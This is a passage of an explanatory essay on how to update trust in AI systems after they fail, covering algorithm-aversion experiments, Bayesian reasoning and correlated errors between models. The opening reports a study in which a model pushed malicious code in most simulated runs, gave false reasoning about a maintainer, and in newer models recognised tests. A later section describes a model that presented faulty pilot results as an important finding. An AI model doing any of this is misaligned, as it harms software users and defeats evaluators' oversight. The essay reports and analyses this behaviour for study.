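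The fault could still be very dangerous, and other models share it to some degree. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Four others did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and two never did.

When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles. Those harmless runs are therefore poor evidence of restraint, just as an enemy's truthful answers to small questions are poor evidence of friendship. GPT-6 Astra's runs are harder to interpret because, in 89 per cent of them, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

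### Good behaviour during tests

Anthropic's newer models did much better in these scenarios. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

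Suppose a faulty system misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, while a sound system never misbehaves. The table shows how much an agent learns when a system passes 100 tests.

| Share of tests the faulty system recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | How far a clean record lowers the odds that a system is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | Divides them by about 38,000 |
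| 90% | 37% | Divides them by 2.7 |
| All | 100% | Not at all |

If the system recognises every test, a clean record, however long, is no evidence about its motives or faults. This is the same problem as in Sobel's model, with tests in place of small questions. A sound system would produce the same record, so it doesn't follow that the newer models are faulty. An agent can learn more from tests that the system can't distinguish from real work, or from checking samples of the work itself.

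A test failure is also hard to interpret if the system thinks its surroundings are not real. It may behave worse in a simulation than it would elsewhere, as a careful driver may crash on purpose in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating these failures as important evidence, because models can be wrong about whether a situation is real. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore do so in actual use. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of some of its models referred to a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from actual use.

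These findings justify lowering trust more after a failed test than raising it after a passed one, but not ignoring everything such a system produces. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no independent way to verify, and say that they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning. They didn't have to believe its false statements about the maintainer to use them as evidence of how the model reached its decisions, much as a harbour office might log the sandbag company's warnings to find out how often it exaggerates.

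## How do people respond when they see an automated system err?

After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, many people stop relying on it, even when the person they turn to instead makes larger ones. A well-known set of experiments found this in 2015, but later studies have often found no such effect, or the reverse. The few studies that measured how far people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy found moderate changes that Bayes' rule could often justify. People make clearer mistakes in what they do next, such as continuing to overestimate their own ability.

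### The 2015 experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* in which a statistical model made better forecasts than people did. In the first study, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's percentile rank among their classmates. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students and career success. The model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

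The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, and a third made forecasts and also saw the model's. The control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all ten new applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

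The table shows the choices, which *An example data analysis* recovered from the original data. It also shows participants' estimates of how often each forecaster came within five percentiles, which they gave after making the paid forecasts.

| What participants saw first | Chose the model | Estimated accuracy of the model | Estimated accuracy of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 65% (59 of 91) | 47% | 37% |
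| Their own results | 63% (57 of 90) | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 26% (23 of 90) | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 37% | 32% |
| True accuracy | | 18% | 14% |

The true figures follow from the average bonuses of $1.78 for the model's ten forecasts and $1.38 for a participant's. Seeing the model's results reduced the share of participants who chose it from about 64 to 24 per cent. Seeing their own results barely changed their choices, although it lowered their opinion of themselves.

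The other studies tested whether the result depended on details of the first study. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Most people avoided the model under every rule. They avoided it most when a forecast only had to be within 20 percentiles, apparently because an easier target made them more confident in themselves.

In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 online participants did a different task. They estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, then chose a forecaster for a single paid estimate. They earned $1 for an exact answer and 15 cents less for each place the estimate was off. The participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it.

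In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. As before, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

The effect varied a good deal in strength. Based on the published test statistics for participants who saw both forecasters and those who never saw the model, the correlation between seeing the model and rejecting it was 0.38 in Study 1 and 0.23 in Study 4. It was only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model had its biggest lead. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough lead would presumably overcome the aversion.

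### Was it a mistake to avoid the model?

The paper's full title includes the claim that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Avoiding the model was an error in the sense that participants in every condition of every study would have earned more on average with it. Of those who saw both forecasters, 83 per cent saw the model do better in the practice round. Even those people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although in Study 3a that difference could have been due to chance.

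But people were right to lose some trust in the model. The control group in Study 1 expected 47 per cent of its forecasts to be within five percentiles, but only 18 per cent were. People who had watched only the model expected 28 per cent, which was still too high. We can use the Beta model to gauge how strong this reaction was. On average, 2.7 of the 15 practice forecasts would have been within five percentiles. An agent that saw this record would fall from 47 to 28 per cent if its prior carried as much weight as about nine forecasts. An agent with a uniform prior would have fallen further, to about 22 per cent.

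The evidence for the model was also weaker than the 83 per cent figure suggests. In Study 1, only about two-thirds of the participants who saw both forecasters saw the model make smaller average errors. Success within five percentiles, which determined pay, was an even noisier measure. If the two forecasters' successes were independent, a typical participant had a 29 per cent chance of beating the model on that measure over 15 forecasts and a 19 per cent chance of equalling it.

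Still, weak evidence for the model is no reason to reject it. The control group expected the model to lead by about ten percentage points, and its true lead was four. Someone who learned this should have become less enthusiastic about the model but still chosen it.

People who saw only the model's results estimated that it was right 28 per cent of the time and that they would be right 33 per cent of the time, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves. Their mistake was to rate their own untested forecasts so highly. If a model built on data from hundreds of students misses about four times in five, the task is probably very hard for a newcomer too. Yet their estimate of their own accuracy was only four percentage points below the control group's, a difference small enough to be chance.

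On average, people who saw both sets of results rated the model as more accurate than themselves, by 37 to 32 per cent, yet 77 per cent of them bet on themselves. These are averages, and people gave the estimates after choosing, so they don't prove that any one person chose a forecaster they thought was worse. But in the confidence ratings from all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model's results.

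One defence of forgiving a person sooner than a machine is that people can learn from their mistakes, whereas a fixed model repeats them. Participants thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Outside the laboratory, that can be a good reason. But participants in Study 1 received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

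Another explanation is that people may enjoy using their own judgement, which cost them only 40 cents on average. That would be a preference rather than an error, but it can't explain Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger's judgement. The word "erroneously" therefore fairly describes many of the choices, but not the loss of trust that preceded them.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

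People may react strongly to a machine's mistakes because they expected none. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people often expected algorithms to perform almost perfectly, then lost trust in them faster than in humans after an error, regardless of the error's context or severity. Someone who thinks a machine might be perfect should abandon that idea at its first error, so a sharp loss of trust may be partly a rational response to an unrealistic prior belief.

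Study 3b measured such expectations. Before seeing any forecasts, participants expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it got six right. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but the true average was about two. Both expectations were far too high, though well short of perfection. Participants who saw the model's results lowered their expectation for it to about 15 states, which was still two and a half times the actual number.

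People might also prefer a forecaster that is occasionally perfect to one that is better on average. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes a proposal by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that people become less sensitive to differences between errors as the errors get larger. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is 5 centimetres out would then matter more to them than the difference between 25 and 30 centimetres. If one forecaster always misjudges the depth of a flood by 10 centimetres, and another is exactly right half the time and 30 centimetres out the rest, someone who judges errors this way might prefer the second, even though its average error is larger.

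Whether that preference is reasonable depends on the consequences of the errors. If a boat's mooring fails whenever the forecast is more than 5 centimetres out, the erratic oracle is the better choice. But such a preference doesn't explain the 2015 results well, because participants thought the model was also more likely than the human to be exactly right. In Study 3b, even among people who held this view, seeing its results reduced the share who chose the model from 63 to 55 per cent.

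### Evidence that points the other way

People often start out favouring algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could revise their guess. Some were told that the figure was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates.

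On average, people moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30 per cent when it was labelled as human. Both groups moved too little. People should generally move halfway towards one other person's guess, and further towards this advice because it was the average of 415 guesses. The algorithm label therefore brought people closer to a sensible response.

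People showed the same preference when they forecast how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

These results don't contradict the 2015 experiments, because these participants did not see the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in 2015 also preferred the model. Their own studies tested what people think of an algorithm before they have any record of it, while the 2015 experiments tested how a record changes their minds.

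*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, more directly challenges the idea that people become averse to algorithms after seeing them err. In two preregistered studies, participants received feedback showing that an algorithm was good but not perfect, which should have produced aversion. They still gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a human. Advice that supposedly combined the two sources received no more weight than purely algorithmic advice.

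The conflict may stem partly from how the experiments let people respond. In the 2015 experiments, people had to choose one forecaster and ignore the other. In the studies by Darrah and colleagues, they could move part of the way towards the advice. A small loss of trust can reverse an all-or-nothing choice but will only slightly reduce the weight people give to advice. This difference can't be the whole reason for the conflict, though, because it doesn't explain why algorithms kept an advantage over humans after people learned that the algorithms were imperfect.

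Repeated use may also matter. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analysed 221,000 of patients' decisions about how much insulin to take. Patients reduced their use of a dosing algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased it after a mistake of their own. This reverses the asymmetry in the 2015 experiments. A follow-up laboratory experiment produced both patterns, with feedback favouring humans when people made a single decision and algorithms when they decided repeatedly.

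The insulin data have the advantage of coming from real patients whose decisions affected their health. But patients who distrusted the algorithm from the start may have used it rarely or never, so the decisions may come mostly from people who were already inclined to tolerate its errors. A patient who has seen hundreds of previous doses also has good reason to react less to one bad dose than a participant who has just started using a model. The laboratory result therefore matters because it suggests that the difference between single and repeated decisions doesn't depend only on who uses the algorithm.

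The broadest comparison is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people favoured AI over humans by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought that AI was more capable and that the task didn't require attention to individual circumstances. When either condition was missing, they favoured humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58 per cent of the time in the first case and 36 per cent in the second.

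A flood oracle would normally meet both conditions. An error could change that by persuading users that the oracle is less capable than a human forecaster, which would turn a modest preference for the oracle into a larger preference for the human. But the meta-analysis covers attitudes to AI and humans in general, so its averages can't show how often a single error does this. The preference for AI was also stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behavior, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely only on ratings.

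In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou also found that participants judging whether answers to economic questions were correct did not systematically favour answers from human economists over those from AI chatbots. Together, these studies make a general dislike of algorithms unlikely. The 2015 effect was real under the conditions of those experiments, but people do not respond that way to every algorithm that errs.

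### How far do people move compared with Bayes' rule?

Studies that ask people for probabilities can compare their answers with a mathematical standard. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each person saw 30 results on average, and people's estimates of an AI system's accuracy moved only about half as far as they should have under the Beta model. Estimates also carried over between tasks, with someone whose final estimate on one task was ten percentage points higher starting the next task three to four points higher.

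This slow updating can be consistent with algorithm aversion, because the 2015 experiments mainly measured choices rather than beliefs. In Study 1, people's estimates of the model's accuracy also fell less than a uniform prior would imply. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether people relied on it, so even a slow change in belief can suddenly change the behaviour of someone who is close to giving up on a system.

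Users often have to respond to an AI system without finding out whether it was right. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this situation with 377 US residents. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the way a source produces its answers.) Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate.

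On average, participants moved their estimates seven percentage points towards the AI's recommendation, and they moved away from it in only about 2 per cent of cases. Estimates hardly changed when the AI agreed with someone who was already nearly certain, and changed most when it contradicted someone who was nearly certain. These large changes are surprising, because a nearly certain person who is contradicted has the most reason to think that the AI has made a mistake.

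The participants also departed from the usual Bayesian pattern, tending to change their estimates more when they had been nearly certain than when they had been unsure. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the person's age, and its answer is "over 21". A participant who had put the chance of that at 50 per cent should go up to 80, a change of 30 points. One who had put it at 5 per cent should go up to only 17, a change of 12 points.

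Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct response when people don't know how the AI produces its recommendations. A participant who thought the AI was almost never wrong could reasonably give up even a strong opinion. But about half of the participants were told about the AI's training, its overall accuracy and how often it made each recommendation for people over and under 21, and they showed the same pattern.

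The clearest conflict with Bayes' rule is that some people reported a probability of 0 or 100 per cent and then revised it, which the rule never allows. They may have meant only that they were very sure, but the Bayesian model still fitted the data worse than two rival models when the researchers allowed for this. In one rival model, people move part of the way from their own belief to the closest belief that agrees with the recommendation. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance that a face is over 21 has further to go to reach agreement than someone who gives 45 per cent, which would explain why they change their belief more.

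People sometimes give AI too little weight, rather than too much, when it disagrees with them. Kovach and colleagues describe earlier research by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which radiologists did this with an AI system's advice about X-rays. Professionals with their own settled methods may respond differently from people guessing ages in an online experiment.

A human's error can also give an AI system a chance to earn trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a term's courses with a simulated academic adviser. For some, the adviser failed to notice that one course was invalid. Some groups had an AI assistant, which either checked the plan when the adviser asked or monitored the conversation and raised problems automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

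Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the same adviser again, even though the mistake did no harm. Seeing the AI catch the mistake did not significantly raise their trust in the AI. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, though the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

Ordinary Bayesian counting predicts much of this imbalance. Suppose a student starts with 95 per cent trust in both the adviser and the AI, with equally strong priors. The ratio derived earlier for the Beta model implies that the adviser's error should lower trust in the adviser 19 times as much as the AI's success raises trust in the AI. Only four of the six groups had an AI assistant, and the groups averaged about 26 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. The result also shows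 that people are intolerant of errors by humans as well as by machines.

### Following a machine after it has failed

People can also trust a system too much after it fails. In a 2016 robotics study by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided 26 people to a room, performing badly for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 people followed it. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible exit.

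The participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't put them in real danger, and followed the robot for that reason, so their behaviour is better evidence of reliance than of trust. Even so, those who had seen the robot fail had a reason for caution that the others lacked, and it made no visible difference to their behaviour.

More recent evidence suggests that, in some settings, people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a group from West Point, the US Military Academy. It counted rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion and accepting incorrect advice as automation bias. The rate of aversion was about 45 per cent in both groups, significantly higher than the rate of automation bias. But people who reject correct advice may do so because they are confident in their first answer, and the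 paper acknowledges that its measure can't distinguish this confidence from distrust of the system.

These results don't mean that overreliance is the smaller danger, because harm depends on the consequences of each mistake as well as on how often people make it. A person who ignores 20 correct flood warnings may lose little if their boats were already safe, while a person who accepts one false assurance may lose all their boats.

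### Do language models discount algorithms?

Language models now often choose between sources on people's behalf, so their biases matter too. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson adapted the 2015 experiment for eight models available in mid-2024. When asked to rate their trust in each source from 1 to 100, all eight gave human experts higher average ratings than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points.

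Their bets showed the opposite bias, favouring the algorithm. The models saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet on one of the two. In half of the trials the algorithm was right 90 per cent of the time and the human 50 per cent, and in the other half these rates were reversed. An ideal judge would therefore have bet on the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on it about 70 per cent of the time, often after seeing it do much worse than the human.

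Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude 4.5. The average gap in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and the models were much better at betting on the more accurate source. Any remaining bias in their bets favoured algorithms. The newer models thus show little sign of the human tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err.

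### Which of these responses are mistakes?

The size of a fall in trust seldom proves that someone has reasoned badly, because a suitable prior can justify almost any fall. In Study 1 of the 2015 experiments, people who saw only the model's results changed their estimate of it as if their prior were worth about nine forecasts, compared with about 20 for people who saw only their own results and were estimating their own performance. Holding a firmer opinion of themselves could be reasonable rather than a double standard, because people had known their own judgement for years and had only just encountered the model. Firm priors could also explain the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues observed. Researchers could test this by asking people beforehand how many results it would take to change their minds.

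It is harder to find a prior that justifies reacting the same way to every error, whatever its severity. A good oracle's forecasts will often be 2 centimetres out, but a forecast that is 2 metres out is much more likely to come from a broken oracle. A prior about the model also cannot justify betting on a source that one considers less accurate, if the only aim is to earn more money. When a good model struggles with a task, anyone who thinks the task is equally hard for people should lower their opinion of the human alternative too.

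Treating a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake is sometimes reasonable. A tired forecaster who misreads a chart may well read it correctly tomorrow, but a program with a faulty rule will make the same mistake whenever the same conditions return. If an oracle fails on a night of heavy rain and an easterly wind, an agent that believes this should expect it to fail again in those conditions. The agent has no reason yet to expect worse forecasts in dry weather, where the faulty rule may never apply.

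## How far should one failure count against other tasks and other systems?

Suppose an agent asks the flood oracle its first arithmetic question, whether 91 is prime. The oracle answers yes, although 91 is 7 × 13. The agent should now check any arithmetic it gets from the oracle. But its trust in tomorrow's flood forecast should hardly change, because the oracle has made 200 correct forecasts, and a system can forecast floods well even if it is bad at arithmetic.

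An oracle's reliability can differ between flood forecasts and arithmetic. A failure on one kind of question is evidence about another kind only if systems that do badly on the first also tend to do badly on the second. Similarly, one system's failure is evidence about a different system only if the two tend to fail together.

### How a failure on one task affects trust on another

The effect depends on how strongly reliability on the two tasks, A and B, is correlated across the systems the agent might be dealing with. Let m be the average reliability of these systems on task A, and let s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> be the standard deviations of reliability on each task, which measure how much the systems differ. Let c be the correlation between the two reliabilities, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

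A system that is poor at task A is more likely to fail at it. After seeing a failure, the agent therefore weights each possible system by its chance of failing at A, then uses those weights to average the systems' reliabilities on B. The result is that trust on task B falls by

c × s<sub>A</sub> × s<sub>B</sub> / (1 − m).

Suppose systems average 90 per cent on tasks A and B, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points on each. One failure at task A lowers trust in a system on A from 90 to 80 per cent. Trust on B falls to 82 per cent if the correlation between systems' success rates on the two tasks is 0.8, and to 88 per cent if it is 0.2.

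A good track record on task B limits how far a failure on another task should lower trust in it. After 200 correct forecasts, the Beta model puts the standard deviation of the oracle's flood reliability at half a percentage point. If the agent expected 90 per cent accuracy in arithmetic, with a standard deviation of ten points, the mistake about 91 can lower its trust in the flood forecasts by at most half a point, however strong the correlation. This limit assumes that the oracle has not changed. If the oracle had answered arithmetic questions correctly for years before this mistake, the agent might suspect a new fault affecting the whole system, and the old forecasts would then be weaker evidence that the oracle is still reliable on floods.

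Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to reset their beliefs when moving to a new task, which would make the carry-over they found a mistake. By the standard above, some carry-over is rational whenever performance on the tasks is correlated. Carrying over three or four points in every ten would be right for a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 if systems varied equally on both tasks. The experiment can't show whether participants assumed such a correlation. Part of the carry-over may only reflect that some people are more optimistic about AI than others.

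### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI system's strengths and weaknesses to follow the human pattern. Among people, failing at an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose a strong student solves 99 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 and 20 per cent. The weak student is then 20 times as likely as the strong one to get an easy problem wrong, but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong.

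An AI system's failures may not depend on how hard the problems are for people. Suppose a good system fails at 10 per cent of problems and a poor one at 30 per cent, at every level of human difficulty. The poor system is then three times as likely to fail whether a problem is easy or hard, so failing an easy problem is no stronger evidence that a system is poor than failing a hard one.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a user judges a system by a single level of ability, which affects its chances on every task. The user also has to estimate how difficult each task is for the system, and does so with

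perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. A user with a λ of 1 assumes that AI systems find hard exactly what people find hard.

The August 2023 version of ChatGPT correctly answered 82 per cent of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. It failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, as measured by the share of online participants who got each problem wrong.

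In the first experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance on ten of the problems, and another 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest. The second group expected a person to solve 85 per cent and 30 per cent. People therefore expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for humans, but their predictions fell only about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person.

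Most of these participants then saw ChatGPT or the person succeed or fail at one problem, and revised their prediction for another. They lowered their prediction for ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. The effect was modest. For each ten points of extra difficulty, the prediction fell by about 0.8 of a percentage point less. Difficulty had about twice as much effect after ChatGPT succeeded or after a person failed.

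These predictions were wrong about ChatGPT, but they may have been reasonable. Someone who knows little about a system has to begin with some assumption, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection can arise from limited information rather than a simple bias. Their next experiment is a tougher test because participants had plenty of chances to learn.

The study used two types of problem. People solved 78 per cent of the easy type and 23 per cent of the hard type, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then chose who should solve ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if all 20 went to the AI.

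According to the model, a user who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on the best plan. If the AI beats people on hard problems, such a user concludes that it is more able and must beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux tried to weaken this reasoning by changing how they presented the AI. Some participants saw an AI named "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, while others saw a "black box". Among 117 participants, 34 per cent gave Morgan both types of problem, compared with 15 per cent for the black box. The share choosing the best plan was 55 per cent with Morgan and 73 per cent with the black box.

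In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but did not increase the share who chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people, so they told the later sample which type of problem was grade-school level and which was high-school level.

### A parenting chatbot's mistakes

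Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have checked, so its answers are sound, but they sometimes address a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

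The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, the users had asked the same question in different words, and parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones.

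Unreasonable mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80 per cent more than reasonable ones did, and their ratings of trust 75 per cent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. In the next three weeks, only 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about six) used it, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

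Everyone judged the same chatbot, so its true accuracy can't explain the difference. The stronger reaction may still have been reasonable, because the participants did not know how Dewey worked, and across chatbots in general, confusing car seats with baby food might well be a sign of poor accuracy. Researchers would have to compare many chatbots to find out. Dreyfuss and Raux measured one system in each setting, which shows that the human pattern can mislead but not how often it does.

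### Expecting too much after a correct answer

People can also generalise too far from success. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant predicted whether an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the prediction.

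For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. For instance, they treated a right answer about a sitcom as irrelevant to arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model on the data to predict when people would revise their expectations. It predicted a 46 per cent chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. This imbalance isn't necessarily a bias, because a failure is more informative than a success whenever trust is above 50 per cent.

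Dreyfuss and Raux think such results fit their model, since people see ability in mathematics as closer to ability in physics than to ability in literature. People thus seem to follow something like the correlation standard, but with correlations learned from other people. This can mislead them. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of three football players through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. Participants who had seen the first answer became more confident about the second.

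A more capable system can therefore be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first soon learn to ask it only about arithmetic. Users of the second may trust it with all three subjects, and if they ask about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

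They compared how well eight models' actual performance matched people's expectations, as predicted by the small language model. GPT-4 did best for a user willing to rely on answers with at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. For a user who insisted on 99 per cent, it did worst, scoring 0.379 out of 1 against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca, though a gap that small could be chance. More strikingly, people's predicted confidence in every model was slightly above 60 per cent on the questions it got wrong.

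### Are newer models still uneven?

Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, but they are still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. Yet it made an elementary mistake when the research group Epoch AI tested it on the group's own work. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

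A person who could solve those mathematics problems would probably have noticed the faulty setup. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's clean style.

The next generation of models was uneven too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, but finds it bad at software engineering.

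In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a business professor, writes that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to recreate a famous literature course as a website and found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second childish. The model did not detect either problem, though it fixed both within minutes once he pointed them out.

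ChatGPT's steady failures on easy school mathematics are a poor description of a leading model in late 2026. A simple arithmetic error from such a model is more surprising than it was from ChatGPT, and could be a sign that something has broken. But a model's skill at arithmetic is weak evidence about its taste in website design, and vice versa.

How much we can infer from one failure about a system's performance on other tasks depends on the systems being compared. Across all the language models of the past few years, performance on different tasks is probably strongly correlated, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Someone who doesn't know which model a service uses can therefore learn a lot from one bad answer. They learn much less if they already know it is one of the current leading models, because those differ mainly in which tasks they do best.

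### From one system to another

People also carry distrust from one AI system to others, which Chiara Longoni and colleagues call "algorithmic transference". In 2023 they published 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on mistakes in public services. An AI system's mistake lowered expectations of another AI system more than a human official's mistake lowered expectations of another official. They attribute the difference to people's belief that AI systems are more alike than humans are.

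Biswas and colleagues describe experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which participants used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others, even unrelated ones. This seems to have happened partly because the failure lowered their confidence that humans and AI could do well together.

Moral failures also affect opinions of other systems. In an experiment by Manoli and colleagues with 720 participants, an assistant's immoral behaviour lowered opinions of all such assistants, about as much for human assistants as for chatbots. In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the wrongdoer a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. This time the immoral behaviour lowered opinions of other AIs but not of other humans.

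Counting one AI system's failure against another can be reasonable. If two benefits offices use the same software, a faulty rule that wrongly rejects a claim in one office will reject similar claims in the other. Two officials who have never met are much less likely to share a mistake. Treating AI systems as more alike than people is therefore sometimes correct, but it is a poor assumption about algorithms with different makers, methods and data.

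### When errors go together

Suppose two flood oracles each err on 5 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, the second still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong on a question that the first got wrong. Suppose instead that half of each oracle's errors come from faults in a river gauge that both use. When the first is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is then about 51 per cent. If the agent learns that the gauge was working, that chance falls to below 3 per cent, because only the second oracle's own errors remain.

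A failure by one copy of a model should count almost fully against another copy. The copies can still give different answers if their operators gave them different instructions, or if the model's output is partly random. Different models can also share faults, because they were trained on much of the same text. If many websites repeat the wrong date for an old flood, models from several companies may all give that date.

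In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, they would agree by chance 33 per cent of the time. Models with the same maker or a similar design agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

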